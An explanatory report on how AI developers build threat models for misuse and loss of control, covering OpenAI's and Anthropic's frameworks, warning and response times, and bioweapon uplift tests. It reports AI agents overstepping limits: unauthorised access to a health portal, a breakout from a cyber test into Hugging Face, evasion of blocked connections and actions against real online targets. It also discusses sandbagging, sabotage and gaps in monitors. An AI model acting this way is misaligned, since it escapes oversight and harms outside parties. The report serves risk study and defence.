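# Threat models for sudden AI misuse or loss of control in developer risk planning

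## What is a threat model, and in what ways can an AI catastrophe be sudden?

A threat model is a written account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources, and what would stop it. The method comes from computer security and national security. AI developers, the companies that train large general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now use it to plan for catastrophes their own systems could contribute to. In its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. It described the threat models behind those policies as "plausible pathways" to catastrophic harm. Some developers also publish risk reports, which are periodic assessments of the catastrophic risk from their models and safeguards.

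### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes an actor, its aim and resources, the steps to the harm, the hardest of those steps, the safeguards and the harm itself. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. The table shows these parts for a shop and then for an invented AI case.

| Part | A shop that keeps its takings overnight | An AI model and a hospital |
|---|---|---|
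| Actor | A burglar working alone | A small criminal group with ordinary computer skills |
| Aim | Cash | A ransom |
| Resources | A crowbar and twenty minutes between patrols | Some money, a few months, access to a capable AI model |
| Steps | Enter, find the safe, open it, leave | Find a weakness in the hospital's network, get in, lock the patient records, demand payment |
| Hardest step | Opening the safe | Finding a weakness that nobody has repaired |
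| Safeguards | A stronger safe, an alarm, a daily trip to the bank | Refusals by the model, checks on who may use it, monitoring by the developer, backups at the hospital |
| Harm | One day's takings | Patients go without treatment |

The hardest step of an attack deserves most of the attention. A model that finds the weakness attackers need to exploit may let a group succeed where it would have failed, while help with drafting the ransom note changes little. Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools.

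A risk scenario is one concrete sequence of events through which a threat model could come true, with a particular group, hospital and weekend. Companies use their own terms for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's framework, which describes "threat scenarios" by the tasks an actor would give the model, the capabilities the actor would exploit and the other tools involved. The company adds that its scenarios cover only part of the route to a catastrophe, because many elements lie outside the model. The evaluators scored the framework at 50% for how precisely it defined its method.

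According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, analysts can start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model could enable it. They can also start with what a model can do and project where that could lead. The Forum says good threat modelling usually does both. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long worked this way, drawing event trees forward from an initial failure and fault trees backward from the disaster, then estimating how likely each branch is. Estimates for AI are much rougher because developers have few past failures to count.

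### Misuse, loss of control and accidents

Misuse is harm that a person causes deliberately with the help of an AI system, as in the attack on the hospital. An accident is harm that nobody intended, caused by a system that people could still direct, correct and stop. For example, if the hospital ran an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, the agent could delete the same records because it misread an instruction. Staff would then switch it off and restore a backup.

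Suppose instead that the agent keeps deleting after staff try to stop it, and that they can end the deletions only by shutting down every computer in the hospital. This is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, or could do so only by accepting extreme harm or expense.

Definitions of loss of control differ in how much has to go wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the strict definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), under which systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a broader definition, the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including cases where a model evades the controls of its developer or user. An agent that got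 around a network restriction for an hour could count under OpenAI's definition but would not under the stricter one.

Misalignment, a system's tendency to act on aims or habits that its developer did not intend, is separate from loss of control. A misaligned system may stay fully under control. People can also lose control without misalignment, as in Gruetzemacher's example of many agents that interact faster than anyone can oversee them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* warns that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

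Planners who concentrate on misalignment can overlook accidents. Google DeepMind based a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) on the premise that severe harm requires a model with both stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes its own list of ways a model used inside the company could cause severe harm, and concludes that ordinary unreliability is one of them. An unreliable model can cause harm without stealth, so evidence that a model cannot scheme does not rule out such accidents.

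### From a threat model to a plan

Developers connect threat models to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies. Google DeepMind derives its thresholds by tracing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and working out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one.

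Campos and colleagues show how this could work for a cyberattack. A developer asks a panel of experts which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large listed company by ten percentage points, then uses that task as a test. The developer also sets a minimum standard for its safeguards and combines the two in an if-then rule: if the model passes the test and the safeguards fall short of the standard, development stops until they meet it. The experts' estimate is the hard part, because the rule depends on their judgement about which step was holding the criminals back.

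A fixed test covers only the routes someone has already imagined. Developers therefore add red-teaming, which means testing a system or a plan by playing the adversary. Campos and colleagues want some of this testing to be open-ended, with no list of risks set in advance. Their example is the growing amount of text that a model can read at once. Analysts had assumed that a model would help with biological weapons only through what it learned in training, but a user can now supply the missing knowledge in the conversation, and a finding like that changes the threat model.

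The plan also has to say when the danger begins. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. A threat model that starts at public release leaves out internal deployment, when the company uses its own model, often before or without releasing it. During this stage, employees may give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure, which raises the risk, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the statement.

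### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who warn of a sudden AI catastrophe may mean a capability that appears between two tests, a harm that unfolds faster than people can respond, or a harm that builds for some time before anyone discovers it.

**A capability appears between two tests.** A developer might test a model in March and find that it cannot do the hardest step of some threat model, then find in June that it can. The ability may have grown smoothly while nobody measured it. The model may also have had an ability in March that the test missed. Better tools and instructions can draw more out of the same model after a test, which is why OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also change how the model behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests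 from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

The precaution here is to leave a margin by strengthening the safeguards before the test result is certain. In December 2025 OpenAI was already planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*. The company has also treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule that out, as it did with its model Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company did not conclude that the model met the threshold until September 1, 25 days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

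**A harm unfolds faster than people can respond.** The developer may know what the model can do, but the event is over or past repair before anyone has decided what to do. The Frontier Model Forum lists "velocity and irreversibility" among the features that distinguish the risks in developers' frameworks, and says that such risks usually lack adequate warning signs. OpenAI's criterion for the same feature is harm that is "instantaneous or irremediable".

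Measures that are already in place and work without a human decision help with this problem, while more testing or a larger team on call does little. Gruetzemacher compares such measures to automatic trading halts on a stock exchange and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. He recommends them for accidental loss of control, where breaking the link between the interacting systems ends the danger. Against a system that works to undermine human control, he proposes deliberate, escalating measures, since an intelligent adversary will adapt to a fixed one. His scheme has a gap when the adversary is also fast, because authorising each escalation takes time.

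**A harm that has been building can seem sudden to those who learn of it late.** On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI discovered this on August 11 while reviewing its models' activity, and told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after the incident, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. The Australian authorities said that the agent had not reached any individual's personal data.

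An automatic brake would not have helped much, because nobody had noticed a problem. Guarding against late discovery requires complete records, regular searches of those records, and monitoring that looks at more than one action at a time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that when models work alone for hours or days, checks on single actions no longer reveal the purpose of the whole run. Restricting what a system can access also helps, because it limits the harm that can build up unnoticed.

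A single catastrophe can be sudden in several of these ways. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case describe "precursor" routes, in which a model in use today weakens the company's safety systems, either on purpose or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. The damage would build slowly and out of sight, but the final harm could still be very fast.

### Warning time and response time

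Two quantities make these cases comparable. Warning time runs from the first sign that could be detected to the point at which the harm can no longer be undone. Response time is the time needed to detect a sign, decide what it means and stop the activity. A plan can rely on warning only if

warning time > detection time + decision time + action time.

This convention is for the comparisons that follow and is not an industry standard. Warning time runs from the moment a sign exists, whether or not anyone sees it, so it includes any time the sign sits unread in a log. In the Australian case, detection alone took 54 days, and any harm that became permanent in that period would have done so before OpenAI knew of it.

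OpenAI has published figures for each part of its response. In August 2026 it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November, describes a central switch for its research systems that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Together these steps take up to just over an hour, plus any time before the monitoring system surfaces the activity. These are OpenAI's own figures, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has disclosed no independent results for the switch.

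On September 20, before OpenAI announced the switch, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot that its restrictions should have blocked. Mediafax reports that the monitoring system detected the event after about 15 minutes, a reviewer began work three minutes later, and the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run should have stopped automatically but did not, and that staff were then unsure whether to stop it. Detection met its target, but most of the delay came afterwards, and a 35-second switch shortens that delay only once a person or an automatic rule has decided to use it.

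Average warning time can mislead planners. If a type of attack usually gives a day's warning but sometimes gives ten minutes, a one-hour response will work most of the time but fail in the cases the plan exists for. Planners need to know how often the warning will be shorter than the response time, but for catastrophes that have never happened, there is no record to estimate this from.

Planners therefore disagree about whether a developer can count on any warning. Those who think it can will focus on tests, monitoring and quick decisions. Those who doubt it want safeguards in place beforehand, which the developer has to pay for even if no catastrophe occurs.

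They also disagree about whether the AI system itself must count as a possible adversary. That possibility is no longer only theoretical, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cyber test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The answer affects how much warning to expect, since an adversary hides signs of what it is doing. The highest of OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers, which the company calls exploratory, describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out its evasion of human control, so nobody could put an upper limit on detection time.

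## Which catastrophes do developers plan for, and how do they choose them?

A developer cannot write a threat model for everything that might go wrong, so each company keeps a short list of catastrophes and bases its tests and safeguards on it. A risk on the list usually gets a capability threshold, regular tests and a rule about what the company must do when a model reaches that threshold. The company's other safety teams may still work on a risk that is not on the list, but the policy has no threshold that would require the company to hold back a model because of it.

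### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, has five criteria that a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely. The table applies them to an invented example, a larger version of the hospital attack in which the same small criminal group locks the records of thousands of hospitals at once.

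| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | The attack on thousands of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Analysts can identify a causal path from frontier AI to the severe harm | A model finds an unrepaired weakness in software that the hospitals share, and the group exploits it |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm | Testers can set the model loose on practice networks and count how many it breaks into |
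| Severe | A plausible threat model leads to severe harm | Thousands of patients could die |
| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that actor or at that cost, using the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI | Criminals locked hospital records before capable AI existed, but a small group with ordinary skills had little chance of reaching thousands of hospitals |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it | Patients suffer within hours, and restoring the records does not bring back the dead |

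The result depends heavily on how the analyst describes the scenario. An attack on one hospital would fail the severity test. If the attacker were a national intelligence service, the risk might fail the "net new" test, because such a service could perhaps have managed the attack in 2021. The attacker's identity matters because, under OpenAI's wording, an outcome counts as new when AI puts it within reach of a weaker actor or makes it cheaper.

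OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so the company cannot dismiss a risk as old just because a rival's model already creates it. If OpenAI compared each new model only with the best one already on sale, the risk could grow to a large danger over many releases, even if each model added only a little.

If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own safeguard requirements. It must first confirm what the rival has done, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

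### Categories and levels

Three areas met all five criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors). OpenAI calls them Tracked Categories. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, described them as areas where OpenAI already had mature tests. OpenAI writes a threat model for each one, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves it.

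Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability opens a new kind of route to severe harm, one with no ready precedent, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

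High and Critical are far apart, as the thresholds for self-improvement show. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it can produce a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and sustain that pace for several months. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

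Five more areas are Research Categories, which could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the criteria:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan such as a cyberattack without human direction
- sandbagging, which means performing differently on a safety test than in real use
- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources
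- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or models that oversee it
- nuclear and radiological threats

These areas have no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI continues to develop threat models for them and adjusts its other work to account for them. For instance, if a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI must either find a test that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

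The first four concern what a model might do by itself, so most of the abilities that could lead to loss of control are not on the tracked list. The framework covers some of them through cybersecurity. It requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability, because a model that could also act alone might break out of its restrictions and disable OpenAI's means of tracking every other risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted soon after the framework's publication, praises this attention to internal deployment as much better than the old version's single sentence on alignment. It also argues that the framework is a weak commitment because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

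### The rewrite of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the decision to the finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability and to the break-in at Hugging Face by another, unreleased model. OpenAI said that the changes were not solely a response to the breach. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds and that much of the framework dated from 2023.

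The breach also showed that when safeguards depend on a capability threshold, a developer may fail to apply them because it wrongly believes a model is below the threshold. OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version of its framework that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra has since reached a Critical level, but as of late November 2026 OpenAI does not appear to have published the updated version.

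OpenAI's statement of November 18 described other changes to its practice: new safety cases, a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development, and a demand for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. None of these changes replaces the five criteria, so the April 2025 text remains the best public guide to which catastrophes OpenAI selects and why.

### Anthropic's four threat models

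Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) devotes a chapter to each of four threat models. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, another covers new ones, a third covers sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation that relies on it, and the last covers automated research and development. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and gives no figure for deaths or dollar losses.

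Anthropic chooses among threats by four considerations:

- High potential damage combined with high likelihood. Anthropic sometimes makes a rough estimate of expected damage (the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, summed over all the harms) and sometimes judges informally.
- A clear role for AI, beyond what other technologies and background conditions already contribute.
- Historical plausibility. A type of attack that has been rare or not very damaging in the past gets lower priority unless AI gives a specific reason to expect a change.
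- Other factors, including whether work on one threat prepares the company for another, and how hard it is to get early warning. The less warning Anthropic expects, the more it favours prevention.

The chance of detecting an attack early affects which risks developers plan for. Anthropic gives biological weapons priority over chemical ones partly because it thinks a chemical attacker would need many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, and each would be a chance to detect the campaign. An attack with a pathogen might give no such chance. OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion serves a similar purpose, but OpenAI tracks only risks that meet it, while Anthropic weighs warning against other factors.

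Sabotage is on the list because it can make other catastrophes more likely. Anthropic prioritises cases in which a model's interference, for example with safety research, raises the chance of a later global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms, such as from a hypothetical 2% to 3%. That increase would add half the expected harm of the original risk, which is enough to put sabotage near the top of the list. Anthropic also expects work on sabotage to give it early practice with problems that more capable models will pose.

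Anthropic judges automated research to have the highest stakes of the four, although its staff have no consensus on how likely the harm is. It worries that very rapid progress could give a sudden and lasting advantage to a country or company, or to an AI system with dangerous aims.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the policy behind the reports, gives two ways to meet the threshold for this threat. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible main cause.

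In Anthropic's example of doubling, the computing power developers use and the efficiency of their methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires a fivefold speed-up over 2024. The baselines differ, but developers would probably reach Anthropic's threshold first.

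Anthropic's February assessment relied on the harder of its two alternatives, rating the risk very low because Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, was far from automating all the work of its researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that research could speed up substantially before full automation, and that this could also add to the threat. The objection is sound on Anthropic's own terms, since the doubling test is meant to catch a speedup that comes before full automation.

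Anthropic has revised the wording of its thresholds several times. Anthropic (2026) records that in May the company changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to follow the threat more closely. That threshold now depends on whether a model could substitute for the few hundred specialists whose expertise is currently the main barrier. By July the sabotage threshold was titled "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", and it covers both inadvertent and deliberate sabotage.

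Anthropic and OpenAI also attach different consequences to the risks they list. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter on paper, because it calls for halting development at the Critical threshold.

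### Starting from the outcome

In its framework, OpenAI starts with areas of capability and assesses whether each could lead to severe harm. Meta, in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, starts with catastrophic outcomes and then looks for ways a model could cause them. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on an earlier Meta framework for its five criteria.

Starting from outcomes keeps a developer from focusing on impressive abilities that don't lead to dangerous ones, but it also makes the plan depend on the initial list of outcomes. A developer that never lists "a model sabotages the safety research on its successor" will not look for the abilities a model would need to do that.

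Google DeepMind also derives its thresholds from paths to harm. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework.

### What the law adds

Two sets of rules now limit developers' choice of which catastrophes to plan for. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, lists four risks for which developers should write risk scenarios. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines the catastrophic risks that large developers must address. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how it complies with both, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

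OpenAI's governance framework covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It classifies a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of property damage or loss in a single incident. The threshold of 50 deaths is far lower than the thousands of casualties in the Preparedness Framework.

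The law has also moved loss of control into the main list of catastrophes that developers plan for. OpenAI's legal category covers a model that evades control or autonomously does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The governance framework applies to released models and sometimes to internal use, where the concern is that a model could get around oversight.

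| Risk | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | OpenAI's legal framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked Category | Two thresholds, for known and new weapons | Named risk with three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research Category | No threshold | Named, with threat models still in development |
| Cyberattack | Tracked Category | No threshold | Named risk with three tiers |
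| Manipulation | Outside the framework | No threshold | Named, but the approach is exploratory |
| Automated AI research | Tracked Category | Threshold | Part of loss of control |
| A model acting against its developer | Four Research Categories | Threshold | Part of loss of control, with mostly exploratory tiers |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | The most severe harms, with no figure | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |

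The law requires OpenAI to account publicly for manipulation and loss of control, which is useful, but it doesn't provide a way to test for them. OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and it considers most of its loss-of-control tiers provisional. The thresholds that could lead it to hold back a model are weakest for the risks where the law added most.

### Risks that are hard to test

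OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable because its thresholds depend on tests. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company has to rely on its own judgment, which commercial pressure may bias. The Research Categories are meant to hold risks that do not yet meet OpenAI's requirements while it works on better threat models and tests.

OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones, but it has no threshold for either. It explains that nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting, and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Anthropic leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its report for the second reason. It thinks access to materials holds attackers back more than knowledge does, so AI would help them less than it would help someone making a biological weapon.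 The difficulty of getting materials is a better reason than secrecy for giving a threat low priority, because it concerns the danger itself, while secrecy only limits what the developer can find out about the danger.

A developer can also lose the ability to measure a risk it already plans for. In February Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.613 on an internal set of AI research tasks. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out the ability of an entry-level researcher, so the test could no longer rule it out. Anthropic turned to other evidence, including a survey of 16 technical staff. None thought three months of work on the model's tools would probably make it a full replacement for such a researcher.

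According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's second report on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests for this risk had reached their ceiling by August. Anthropic kept the threat model but expressed less confidence in its rating. Read strictly, OpenAI's criterion would let a developer drop a risk just as its models became too capable for the tests to measure, although OpenAI has not done this.

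### Harms that build slowly

Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, a harm that takes years still qualifies if nobody could feasibly repair it. OpenAI tracks self-improvement partly because it fears an acceleration that would be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to reverse. The criterion excludes harms that are both gradual and repairable, so OpenAI has to judge in advance which harms those are.

Persuasion is the main example of a risk that OpenAI removed from its Preparedness Framework. The first version tracked it and set a Critical level for a model persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act. OpenAI removed it in 2025 because it did not fit the framework's criteria or its definition of severe harm, and because many of the problems needed solutions across society. The company still bans the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates influence operations.

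In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) found this unconvincing. He accepts that society must respond to persuasive AI but does not think this relieves OpenAI of its own responsibility to respond. He also reports that when he asked o3, one of OpenAI's models, it recommended restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category.

There is a reasonable case for treating manipulation differently. OpenAI argues in its legal framework that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand, because much of the danger lies in organised campaigns. A laboratory test of one model may reveal little about a campaign that runs for months on many accounts. The argument depends on someone noticing the campaign while its effects can still be undone, which is hardest when the harm builds gradually. A figure for deaths or damage in a single incident does not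 help much either, since the harm from a campaign may not come from a single incident.

### Cyberattack in Anthropic's plan

Anthropic's list has no threat model for people who use Claude to carry out cyberattacks. The company does not explicitly explain this omission in its February discussion of the criteria, but it does say that robust defences are hard to build against biological and chemical weapons, whereas defenders can mount them against cyberattacks. It also assigns its threat intelligence team to monitor AI-assisted cyberattacks. The chapter on automated research does mention cyberwarfare, as one of several fields in which fast progress could upset the balance of power.

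The omission became harder to defend over the summer. As ai.rud.is recounts, the August report again had no chapter or formal rating for cyberattack, even though offensive cyber ability prompted more of its changes than anything else. The UK AI Security Institute had run one test challenge 122 times on several models, with normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately granted. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets online. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions. Mainly because of these results, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

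That change covers only part of the danger. Anthropic counted the incidents under misalignment because the models had gone beyond what anyone asked of them. None of the four threat models covers a criminal who uses the same abilities on purpose. Anthropic did consider this possibility with Mythos 5, which it held back from general release and first offered by invitation through a programme to secure critical software. But that decision applied to only one model, and no threshold in the policy required it.

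In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, again writing as thezvi, called the exclusion of cyberattacks odd. He understood the argument that they may not be catastrophic enough by themselves, but thought that a developer has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic's reasoning about sabotage supports him. Sabotage is on the list because it makes other catastrophes more likely, and a model that can break into well-defended systems could also make them more likely, for example by helping a thief steal a model and run it without safeguards.

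Adding a risk category to a framework does not guarantee that a developer will prevent the harm. OpenAI had tracked cyber capability since the first version of its framework, and its 2025 threat model described a model that breaks out of its restrictions. The break-in at Hugging Face happened anyway, because OpenAI misjudged the model involved and left its new monitoring off.

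## How is sudden misuse by people specified and tested?

After listing a kind of misuse, a developer has to describe the threat in enough detail to test it. That means naming a type of attacker, estimating how much a model would help that attacker, and working out how much of that help the safeguards would block. Developers have published the most about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

### A misuse threat model, worked through

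Suppose, as an invented example, that a small group wants to kill many people with a known biological weapon. An analyst might fill in the threat model like this:

- Actor: three people with undergraduate science degrees and almost no laboratory experience
- Resources: modest savings, six months, the internet and a capable AI model
- Hardest step: laboratory work that normally takes years of practice beside an experienced colleague
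- Uplift: the model answers some of the questions that the group would have asked that colleague
- Safeguards: refusals, filters and account checks at the developer, plus suppliers and police outside it
- Harm: thousands of deaths

Testers can design most of their experiment from this list. They recruit people who resemble the actor, give them similar time and tools, and measure how often participants get past the hardest step with and without the model.

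The result still has to be turned into an estimate of risk. A simple way is to multiply four quantities:

expected harm per year = number of possible actors × chance that each one tries × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

All the numbers in the table below are invented and round. The last column shows a different threat, in which a few expert teams work on a far more destructive weapon.

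| | Small groups, no AI | Small groups, model without safeguards | Small groups, model with safeguards | Expert teams, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actors | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Chance that each tries in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 20 |
| Attempts per year | 10 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
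| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 1,000 | 280 | 1,000 |

Without safeguards, the model makes each attempt five times as likely to succeed. Twice as many groups try because they expect the model to help, so expected deaths rise tenfold.

The third column assumes that safeguards keep nine groups in ten from getting any help. Eighteen of the twenty attempts then have the old chance of success and two have the higher one, which gives 280 expected deaths. The two groups that get through account for 80 of the extra 180 deaths. The other 100 come from the ten additional attempts, even at the old chance of success. A developer that measured only how well its filters work would miss these 100 deaths.

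Averages also don't show how rare the event is. In this example, 100 expected deaths a year means an attack that kills 10,000 people about once a century. With the unprotected model, the attack comes about once a decade, but there is still roughly a one-in-three chance that a given decade passes without one. Several years without an attack are therefore weak evidence of whether the danger has grown.

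If each of the four quantities could be three times too high or too low, the estimate, which is their product, could also be 81 times too high or too low. Developers mostly report risk in words such as "low" and "very low" rather than numbers, and thezvi points out that these words have no strict definition, so the final rating depends partly on impression.

The chance that someone attempts misuse is especially hard to estimate, although developers see some attempts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. The news outlet WDBO reports that unnamed actors had tried to use the company's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. These cases are only a minimum, because they exclude attempts that nobody noticed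 and attempts with other companies' models.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has separate threat models for known and new chemical and biological weapons, each with a corresponding capability level. The two models differ in much the same way as the small groups and expert teams in the table.

CB-1 concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's documentation, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Within this category, Anthropic prioritizes pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

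CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. It covers moderately resourced teams, including secret weapons programmes, that may have expert backing. A model would have to contribute roughly as much as a team of world-class specialists. Anthropic considers each step towards such a catastrophe plausible (someone makes a serious attempt, it works, and someone uses the weapon or lets it escape) but the whole sequence highly unlikely. In February 2026 it still rated this risk "low", one step higher than the "very low" it gave known weapons, because it was much less certain. It had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most.

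The February evidence on CB-1 included an exercise in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. Participants with only the internet averaged 25%, while those with Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, without safeguards averaged 63%. This was 2.53 times the internet-only average, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. Every plan contained errors serious enough to make it fail.

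Anthropic did not repeat the exercise with Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February. It keeps these expensive trials for weaker models, where the result determines how much protection the model needs. Opus 4.6 already had the company's enhanced protections, known as ASL-3, so a trial would not have changed the level of protection. The drawback is that nobody measures how much the strongest models would help an attacker who got past those protections.

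For CB-2, Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to use Opus 4.6 to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus. Anthropic had decided beforehand that 1.8 or more critical failures would rule out the dangerous level of ability, and the protocols averaged 5.6. Specialists who questioned the model over two days found it useful for working faster and more broadly, but also found that it invented citations and could not reliably tell good ideas from implausible ones.

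Anthropic raised its assessments of its models' capabilities during 2026. In February it was highly uncertain whether Opus 4.6 met the CB-1 threshold. According to *CB Threat Models*, Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, had probably crossed it and could save even experts substantial time. The investment platform Webull reported that by August Anthropic was acting as though its models could significantly assist the relevant attackers.

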